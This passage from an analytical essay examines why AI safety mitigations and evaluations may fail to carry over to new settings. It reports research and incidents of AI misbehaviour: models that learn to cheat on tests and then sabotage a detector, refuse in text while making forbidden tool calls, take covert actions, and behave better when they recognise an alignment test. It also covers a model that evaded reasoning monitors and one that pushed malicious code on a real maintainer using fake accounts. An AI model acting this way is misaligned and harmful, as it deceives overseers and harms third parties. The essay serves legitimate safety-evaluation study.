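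Each of these tests used only about ten original answers, so the exact figures mean little. On HarmBench, the graders scored 68% even on exact copies, so layout can't explain all the failures. Still, the study suggests that a grader that tolerates one kind of change on one benchmark may not tolerate another.

Graders do far better when a question has a definite answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models on 600 pairs of difficult questions and answers, giving them the correct answer to each question. On average, the models were 96.5% accurate at judging whether the answers were right, and asking them to reason less made no difference. The true figure may be a little lower, because a vote among the same models decided most of the reference labels.

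The wording of the grader's instructions mainly affected which kind of mistake it made. With a minimal prompt, 81% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct, compared with 52% for a long prompt with detailed rules and examples. Such a change shifts the measured rate by only about 2 points when 3.5% of verdicts are wrong, but it would matter much more if a third of them were.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models rate the toxicity of about 500 sentences and compared the ratings with those of human annotators. After conversion to a seven-point scale, most were close to the human average, but changing only the rating scale could move a model's average by as much as 0.93 points. Much of the discrepancy came from a scale running from −3 to 3, on which the models overrated toxicity, perhaps because they took zero to mean "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". An evaluator who uses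 one scale to test a model without a mitigation and another to test it with one could mistake this shift for an effect of the mitigation.

Human labels have errors too. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked graders which of two answers was better, then asked again with the order swapped. When the answers were similar in quality, even the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, contradicted themselves in nearly a quarter of cases. People contradicted themselves in about a third of comparisons on complex tasks. Choosing between two similar answers is harder than spotting a dangerous one, but a grader's sensitivity and specificity are always measured against someone's labels.

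Reading a grader's explanations is a poor way to check it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari et al., 2026) falsely labelled one answer in each pair as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, the swap changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer by 71 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate changed by 16 points. Neither model's explanations ever mentioned the dates. All six models tested were older ones, but the result is a good reason to hide from any grader whether the mitigation was on. For example, a grader that reads the whole conversation will see any mitigation instruction in the system message.

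### An attack that fell from first to last

Grader errors have changed a ranking in safety research. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its grader-flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful.

Best-of-N sends a model up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of the same request and succeeds if the grader flags any of the answers. Suppose every answer is harmless and the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers is

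$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

The attack would almost always appear to succeed, so an evaluator who tested a mitigation against repeated attempts like these could conclude that it was useless even though it had stopped every harmful answer.

That ranking was of attacks and Fiedler's was of models, but *PRISM*'s audits come close to showing a reversal for a mitigation. The edit helped the larger Llama model more when Claude graded the responses, but helped the smaller one more when Grok did. However, the smaller model's audit covered fewer responses.

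Mitigations that produce unusual text are likely candidates for a reversal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the example of Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to answer unsafe requests with meaningless text. The researchers did not test it but suspect its outputs would be even harder to grade. A developer choosing between Circuit Breakers and an ordinary refusal instruction would need human labels for both.

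### Surrogate outcomes

Even a perfect grader would measure only text. If a developer wants to prevent real-world harm, a harmful answer is what medical researchers call a surrogate outcome, an easier-to-measure substitute for the outcome that matters.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed the danger of judging a treatment by a surrogate, in this case irregular heartbeats, instead of by deaths. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Many prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, believing this would save lives. CAST enrolled patients whose irregular beats one of these drugs had suppressed, then randomly assigned them to continue taking it or to take a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues published the results in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or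 flecainide had died, more than double the death rate in the placebo group, where 26 of 743 had died.

Irregular beats did predict death in untreated patients, but that was not enough to make them a good surrogate. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition. Once the surrogate $S$ is known, knowing whether someone received the treatment $A$ should tell a researcher nothing more about the real outcome $Y$:

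$$P(y \mid s, a) = P(y \mid s).$$

The condition fails if the treatment affects the real outcome other than through the surrogate, as in CAST, where the drugs could themselves trigger fatal heart rhythms. It also fails if the surrogate is only a symptom of the underlying problem, so that suppressing it leaves the problem in place.

Checking the condition requires data on the real outcome, at least for some treatments. Medical researchers therefore also use many trials that measured both outcomes to check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate had larger effects on the real outcome. A surrogate that passes this test for one class of drug may still fail for a drug that works differently. Similarly, a grader's score that predicted harm well for filters might predict it poorly for edits to a model's activations.

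Suppose a model can use tools, and the surrogate is a refusal in the text while the real outcome is a harmful tool call. Without a mitigation, the model refuses 20% of harmful requests. It makes the harmful call in 10% of the cases where it refuses and 90% of those where it doesn't, which is 74% of all cases. A mitigation then raises refusals to 70%. If those two call rates stayed the same, harmful calls would fall to 34%. But if the mitigation mainly trained the model to write refusals, and it now makes the call in 60% of the cases where it refuses, harmful calls would fall only to 69%.

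### Refusing in words while making the call

Real models sometimes refuse in text and make the forbidden tool call anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in settings such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, then asked them to do things the rules forbade, such as retrieving patients' records. The study includes 17,420 runs. A program checked the tool calls against fixed rules, so that part of the scoring did not depend on a language model's judgement.

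As a mitigation, some runs included a safety instruction telling the model to check that each action was authorised and to explain its objection instead of going ahead. The table shows the instruction's effect on two outcomes, each measured as a percentage of runs with a forbidden request.

| Model | Forbidden call, without → with instruction | Refusal in text plus forbidden call, without → with |
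|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 → 5 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 → 27 | 21 → 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 → 43 | 4 → 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 → 62 | 4 → 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 → 36 | 8 → 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 → 40 | 7 → 4 |

The instruction reduced forbidden calls in every model, so its benefit extended to the models' actions. But a grader that read only the final text would have counted every run in the last column as safe. DeepSeek's share of such runs rose from 4% to 7% with the instruction on, so a text-only grader would have overstated the benefit there.

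A model's other instructions also affect how well its refusals predict its actions. When Cartagena and Teixeira encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, it made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) in which it refused in text. Under the same instruction, Claude did so in 7% of the runs in which it refused.

Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. The researchers scored the last message, after all tool calls had finished, so a model that retrieved a record and then declined to reveal it because its contents were confidential would count as both refusing and making a forbidden call. In a real system, the retrieval might be a breach, but it is less serious than passing the record on.

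A model can also have a low rate of forbidden calls because it rarely uses tools, even if its judgement is poor. Without the instruction, Claude's rate was low largely because it used no tools in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models made a forbidden call at least three-quarters of the time. A mitigation that discouraged all tool use would look safe by this measure.

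Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from the tools' output. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the study could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. Without the safety instruction, it lowered the share of runs in which the model's answer contained personal data by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. So whether the software worked depends on whether the developer cares about attempts or leaks.

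*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a similar gap in two older models. The models worked for a simulated bank that allowed no transfer above $1,000. Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules when it could only write text, but it broke them in 12% to 85% of cases when it could make transfers, depending on how the request was framed. Mistral 7B broke the rules in up to 18% of cases in text and up to 76% with tools, but for requests framed as emergencies the rate was 18% either way.

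In one example, a model split a $2,000 request into two $1,000 transfers, which the bank's policy also prohibited. A program that compared each transfer with the limit would have found no violation. Checking actions instead of words removes one source of error, but the evaluator still has to define the forbidden action correctly.

### What rescoring can settle

If two graders disagree about a mitigation, rescoring stored responses can settle what those responses contain. People can label a random sample from each condition without knowing which condition a response came from. The sample should include responses that the original grader passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used labels only for responses that a grader had flagged, so the researchers could correct for false alarms but not for harm the grader had missed.

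With 200 labelled answers in each condition, an evaluator could estimate a fall from 30% to 10% to within about 8 points without using a language-model grader. A good grader can make the estimate more precise by scoring the remaining answers.

Rescoring can also provide a measure that is closer to real harm if the developer kept enough information. A developer with a full log of tool calls can count forbidden actions instead of refusals, but one who stored only the final messages would have to run the test again.

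No grader can determine from a stored response what would have happened next. A real database might have rejected a call that a simulated tool accepted. A user who was refused might have rephrased the request or asked another model, and one who received dangerous instructions might never have followed them. To learn about these outcomes, a developer has to run new tests with more realistic tools, continue the conversations with real or simulated users, or collect reports of actual incidents.

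Tests can at least measure outcomes closer to actual harm. Yu and colleagues found that, on one type of request, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the system blocked such transfers, but completed one in 41% when the system allowed them. A developer interested in financial losses would learn more from the 41% figure, while one worried about what the model might do with a better tool would learn more from the 82% figure.

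Actual incidents are usually too rare to replace these surrogates. If one conversation in 100,000 led to real harm and a mitigation halved that rate, a trial would need nearly 5 million conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most developers will have to judge a mitigation by what the model writes and attempts, and use the few incidents they see to check whether those measures still predict harm.

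## Where else have safety interventions failed to carry over, and why?

Safety training often fails to carry over to new settings. It changes the model's own weights, so a developer might expect it to carry over better than a probe or an edit fitted to a few prompts. The reasons it doesn't are mostly familiar from clinical trials. Sometimes the training left out a whole kind of case, and sometimes the test itself changed the model's behaviour.

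### Good answers, bad actions

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They started with a model with knowledge of some ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high score. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

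The researchers next used chat-like prompts for standard safety training, which rewards the answers that raters prefer. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled those chats but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. The safety training contained no agent tasks, so it did not overlap with the setting where the model still misbehaved.

Widening the safety training beyond chat-like prompts helped, since it supplied some of the missing cases. Preventing the cheating also worked. The oddest remedy was to add a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%, probably because it no longer learned to connect cheating with misbehaving in general.

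*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites this failure in a broader argument. Current safety training consists mostly of short exchanges, so it does little to shape what a model does late in a long task. A developer who relies on it for an agent assumes that good behaviour extends both to new situations and to new software around the model, with tools and instructions that were not in the training.

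An incident in July 2026 shows how far a model's actions can diverge from its answers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge and internet access. The institute had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the challenge, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

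Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's running summary of its earlier work, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In each run, they then either let the model continue with the task or asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

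After about four additions, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would do harm. But the result depends partly on the question the models were asked. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

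Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's safety training generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training details that could confirm this. An evaluator who only asked the model questions would have missed the problem, just as a grader that checks only text misses a forbidden tool call.

### Safety training that did carry over

Collecting more agent tasks may not be enough to make safety carry over to new ones. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares imitating a teacher that does its tasks safely with imitating one that ignores safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but generalizing to new tasks was considerably harder with the safe teacher.

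The paper attributes this to a complicated relationship between a task and the safe way of doing it. For example, an agent clearing out a temporary folder should delete old files, but the same action would be disastrous if the folder held the only backups. Knowing how to delete files is useful in both cases, but knowing when to stop depends on details that differ from one job to the next.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports a better outcome. In its tasks, an agent can earn more reward by taking a shortcut that breaks a rule, such as a limit on what it is permitted to do, but it can always finish the task without breaking the rule. Safe behaviour learned on some of these tasks extended to new tasks and scenarios, and to rules with different wording. The agent also adapted when the researchers widened its permissions, which suggests that it had not just learned to refuse.

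Rule-breaking that agents had learned for reward also carried over to new tasks. Agents could learn it even when only a minority of the training tasks rewarded it.

The result may be more hopeful because the context in these tasks determines what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that has learned to look for limits and respect them can do so wherever they are visible. That skill helps less when the agent has to work out for itself what would be dangerous.

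The effects of safety training can also last through later training for a different purpose. Earlier studies of chat models had found that even harmless further training can erode safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested for this in agents, using ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. The requests are legitimate, but a careless agent could do damage while carrying them out. Models trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gain, although the researchers had expected the helpfulness training to make them much less safe.

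This is good evidence that safety training can outlast a change to the model, but weaker evidence that it can outlast a change of tasks. The study covers accidents rather than attacks, and defences tested on fixed attacks have often done much worse against attackers who adapt.

### Agents that behave worse in teams

Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that uses hospital records to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

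No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. The budget covers treatment for at most 14, so even a perfect program that stayed within it would catch only half the cases. Catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The safety score was the share of cases caught, so it depends heavily on which goal the agents put first.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers. The manager split the job into eight parts for the programmers, who could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

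The second task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer could not have predicted these gaps by testing the model alone, or even by testing a team on the other task.

Teams violate the no-interference condition because their members affect one another. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it was harming patients, and whether any tried to fix it. All three were less common when Mythos Preview worked in teams than when it worked alone.

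The researchers then estimated how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after they adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team, in points | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
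| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. Most of the lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, as one would expect if a lead helps by getting problems noticed and fixed. The safety document was a set of requirements the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It didn't make agents more likely to check the whole program, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts.

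This analysis is weaker evidence than an experiment that required some teams to test their work. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The remedies have stronger support because the researchers tested each one directly. On the sepsis task, only the lead and document together reliably brought teams back into the range of single agents. On the news task, this combination brought teams to within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

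The study makes a value judgement by taking the single agent's choice as the standard, since a team that kept to the hospital's budget was arguably also following its instructions. But a company that had approved the model because of how it made this trade-off when it worked alone would have got quite different behaviour from a team.

### Fewer covert actions, in tests that looked like tests

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately hiding or distorting information that matters to a task. They taught the models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. On 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

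Those are reductions of about 97% on unfamiliar tests, but some of the benefit might disappear in real use. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely.

Let $g$ be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, $b_T$ its rate of covert actions in those runs, and $b_U$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

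$$m = g\,b_T + (1-g)\,b_U.$$

Suppose a model acts covertly in 1% of the test runs it recognises as tests and 20% of those it doesn't. If training changed only the share it recognised, from 10% to 90%, the measured rate of covert action would fall from 18.1% to 2.9%. The rate in real use would not improve, because users' requests are not tests.

The same formula shows how often o3 would have to recognise tests for recognition alone to explain its whole improvement. If recognising a test never makes o3 behave worse, its rate of covert action in unrecognised tests was at least 13% before training. If that rate stayed the same, a measured rate of 0.4% afterwards means that at most 0.4/13, or about 3%, of tests went unrecognised. Because some tests are more likely to prompt covert action than others, the more exact requirement is that o3 recognised about 97% of the tests in which it would otherwise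 have acted covertly. It seems unlikely that o3 recognises tests that reliably, so the training probably did make it more honest, though it is unclear by how much.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that counting the runs in which a model mentions a test gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises tests. Comparing only the runs with no such mention before and after training would not solve the problem, because training may change which tests the model comments on. The two groups of runs could then contain different tests.

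A better approach is to directly change the model's awareness of being tested. The same paper cites an Anthropic experiment that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from expressing this awareness. In some cases, the model became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. An evaluator could repeat such an experiment with and without a mitigation to see how much of the mitigation's benefit remains.

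### Behaviour under observation

People also behave differently when someone is studying them. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers in the 1920s and 1930s, though historians dispute how strong the original evidence was. If observation changes the treated and untreated groups by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct. But observation can improve behavior so much that the treatment has little room to improve it further. Suppose 60% of patients take their pills at home and 90% do so in a trial. A reminder service that would add 20 percentage points at home can add at most 10 in the trial.

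A mitigation that makes a test easier to recognise is like a drug whose side effects let patients work out that they are not on the placebo. The treatment and placebo groups then differ in what they believe as well as what they took.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between a model's awareness that it is in a simulation and its awareness that it is in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as intended. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do in reality, so the test overstates the danger. A model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may behave unusually well, so the test understates the danger.

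These beliefs can be wrong, as in the July incident, when Mythos 5 treated a real maintainer as part of the exercise. One of its arguments was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. The researchers found clearly invalid arguments in the models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

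Järviniemi and colleagues measured how common such attacks were by giving eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a specified target. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else, and the reason it usually gave for not doing so.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
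| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement came from better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

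GPT-5.5's rate was 0%, but the model held back mainly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack where there are fewer of them. A more capable model might also get past those obstacles, which could partly explain why the later GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had higher rates.

### When two tests disagree about the safer model

OpenAI's own test and the institute's challenges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In the institute's challenges, Astra attempted an attack more than four times as often as Sol.

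The two tests don't strictly contradict each other, because going beyond a target covers more than delivering malicious code. They are also hard to compare because Astra stated in 89% of the institute's runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, while Sol did so in 24%. Astra might have been more careful if the people on the other end had seemed real. Even so, a company choosing the safer model would have picked a different one depending on which test it used.

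Järviniemi and colleagues argue that bad behaviour remains important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Some models say this in real use too, and Mythos 5 was wrong about it in the July incident. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model has recognised an alignment test, because the evaluator learns little about how the model would behave at other times.

In February's *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release. That November, OpenAI reported in a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed about as well on most alignment tests.

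Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes the similar scores as a sign that behaviour has worsened, arguing that tests become more misleading over time. The formula gives this argument some support. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and it recognises more of them, its measured rate of misbehaviour should fall. If the rate stays the same, the model must be behaving worse in at least some runs. However, the new model may mention tests more often without recognising more of them than the old one did.

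Evaluators can try to make tests harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. That result dates from April, before GPT-6 Astra was released, and later models may be better at telling the two apart.

Evaluators can also read the full record of each run. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considers it. Evaluators can see the difference in the record if the model writes its reasoning down. But according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, so reading the record may become less useful.

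### Which cases reach the public

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often safety interventions fail. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to explain the gap between single agents and teams, so they chose tasks on which earlier work had found one. A gap as large as the 59 points on the sepsis task therefore shouldn't be expected on a typical job. They also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals and found a clear gap with Opus 4.1, the model for which earlier work had reported one, but smaller gaps with most of the others.

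Published results can make safety mitigations seem to fail in new settings more or less often than they do. Researchers have good reasons to publish failures, which are often more surprising than successes and more useful to other developers, while companies have reasons to publish successes, especially when they announce a new model. Suppose 100 mitigations are tested in a new setting and 20 fail. If researchers publish half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, readers will see 10 failures and 8 successes, an apparent failure rate of 56%. If a company publishes a tenth of the failures and half of the successes, readers will see 2 failures and 40 successes, an apparent failure rate of 5%.

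A success can also attract attention because it is surprising. The finding that 84% of safety gains survived helpfulness training stood out because researchers expected the opposite.

Many failures probably never become public because developers fix them before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one that did. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, gave an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused more often in the same conditions.

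SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers made up for the model's missing refusals. If an outside tester had not published its findings, the public might have seen only the final version. The perfect score after the repair comes from the same test that revealed the problem, so on its own it doesn't show how the model handles other dangerous requests.

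Anthropic has tried to check whether its list of known failures is complete. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some relevant ones. A fourth incident came to light in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

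Dividing the four incidents by all 481 million transcripts understates the failure rate, because few of those transcripts gave a model the opportunity to fail. An automated scan for signs of internet access and similar clues picked out 9.2 million for closer review. All four incidents occurred in tests built by one outside partner. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

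The rate is much higher when the opportunity is common. The UK institute's July tests, which Anthropic's search did not cover, included internet access by design. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Those 43 runs are more informative than the 481 million transcripts for a company about to give an agent internet access and a difficult security task.

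## Can understanding the mechanism replace testing in the new setting?

A developer who knows why a mitigation works can sometimes tell where it will fail without testing it there. For example, anyone who knew that Kramár and colleagues' linear probe averaged its scores over all tokens could have predicted that it would fail on very long prompts. That prediction is easy because people designed the averaging step. The steps inside the language model itself came from training, so researchers have to work them out by experiment and can get them wrong, as with DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer.

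Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, often hope to understand models well enough to routinely predict whether a mitigation will work in a new setting. If a mitigation works through a certain mechanism and the target has it too, the benefit should carry over, but it is hard to find out whether the target has that mechanism.

### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel examined this difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about applying causal claims from one population to another. Toxicologists test a chemical on rats because they can't ethically test it on people. The result applies to people only if the chemical acts on both species in a similar way. But a toxicologist who already knew in detail how the chemical acts on people would not need to test it on rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

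*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a schematic version of the problem. Suppose an experiment shows that $X$ affects $Y$ by changing $Z$. To confirm that the same mechanism operates in the target setting, a researcher would have to show that $X$ changes $Z$ there and that $Z$ changes $Y$. Those findings would already establish that $X$ affects $Y$ in the target setting, so the original experiment would add nothing.

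Reweighting has the same problem. A developer who reweights a benchmark by prompt length assumes that length changes the mitigation's effect by the same amount in real prompts as in the benchmark. To check this, the developer would have to run the mitigation on real prompts of different lengths, which would measure the effect directly.

In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott objects that if we assume two settings are alike until someone finds a difference, extrapolation is easiest to justify where we know least. A developer who had never looked at the prompts in the new setting would have found no differences, and so could extrapolate freely.

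### Comparing only the stages that matter

Steel replies that researchers need to compare only the stages of the mechanism where the two populations are likely to differ in ways that affect the outcome. A late stage is especially informative if every effect of the cause has to pass through it, because an important difference earlier in the chain would show up there. Steel calls this method comparative process tracing.

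The main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They caused liver cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The early chemical steps were similar, but at a later step mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, a product of the poison bound to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers could therefore conclude, without running a trial on people, that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were.

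Khosrowi points out that people had already been exposed to aflatoxins, so researchers had records of both the suspected cause and the disease. Someone planning a new policy has no such records. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region because people hung them over their beds, but people in another region might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever received a net, researchers can't learn this from data on past use.

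Researchers could still test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net. Khosrowi thinks this kind of evidence can support an extrapolation, although people may misjudge their own behaviour and their answers won't give the size of the effect.

Evaluators can often test a language model mitigation directly on prompts from the new setting, which is usually easier than tracing its mechanism. Tracing is more useful when the outcome is hard to measure. For instance, with only 50 résumés from a new industry, a developer could hardly detect a 3-point racial gap in interview rates. But the developer could check whether changing the name on a résumé still moves the model's activations along the direction that Karvonen and Marks's edit resets. If it doesn't, the edit is unlikely to help.

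Even if the activations do move, the edit may still fail, because race could also influence the decision along another direction. A language model rarely has a single direction that every effect must pass through. The check also would not reveal side effects, such as the near-total rejection of applicants that Nguyen and Tan found with bulleted lists.

### What a cause needs in order to work

*Presidential Address* (Cartwright, 2012) distinguishes "it works somewhere" from "it will work for us". A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, combined feeding, health care and education for mothers. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh copied the programme. After six years, malnutrition was as common in areas with the programme as in those without it, although carers in the programme areas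 knew more about feeding children. The usual explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law controlled the food, so teaching mothers changed little.

Cartwright calls the other things a cause needs its support team. In a simple equation for the outcome,

$$Y = a + bX + W,$$

$X$ is the policy and $W$ is the contribution of unrelated causes. A trial estimates the average of $b$, which depends on whether the support factors are present. The average will be the same elsewhere if each combination of support factors is equally common there, and otherwise would match only by coincidence.

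A mitigation that depends on several conditions can lose most of its effect when each condition holds less often. Suppose a mitigation lowers the rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points when three independent conditions all hold, and does nothing otherwise. If each condition holds for 90% of benchmark prompts, all three hold for 73%, and the average reduction is 14.6 points. If each holds for 60% of real prompts, all three hold for 22%, and the average reduction is 4.3 points.

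Support factors are effect modifiers, and a developer who has recorded them can reweight by them. Cartwright's approach is most useful for finding modifiers that nobody thought to record. *Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025) recommends drawing the steps from a policy to its goal, then listing what each step needs, what could stop it and what could protect it. For example, a tax on sugary drinks may reduce sales by raising the price, but only if shoppers notice the increase and mind it more than they value the drink. The tax could also work by reminding shoppers of health warnings, but only if they care about their health and connect the price with the warning.

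Where the same tax could succeed therefore depends on how it works. Similarly, an anti-bias instruction might work because the model follows the rule, or because the instruction makes the prompt look like a test of bias. If it works by making the prompt look like a test, adding realistic company details could weaken it even though the model still understands the rule.

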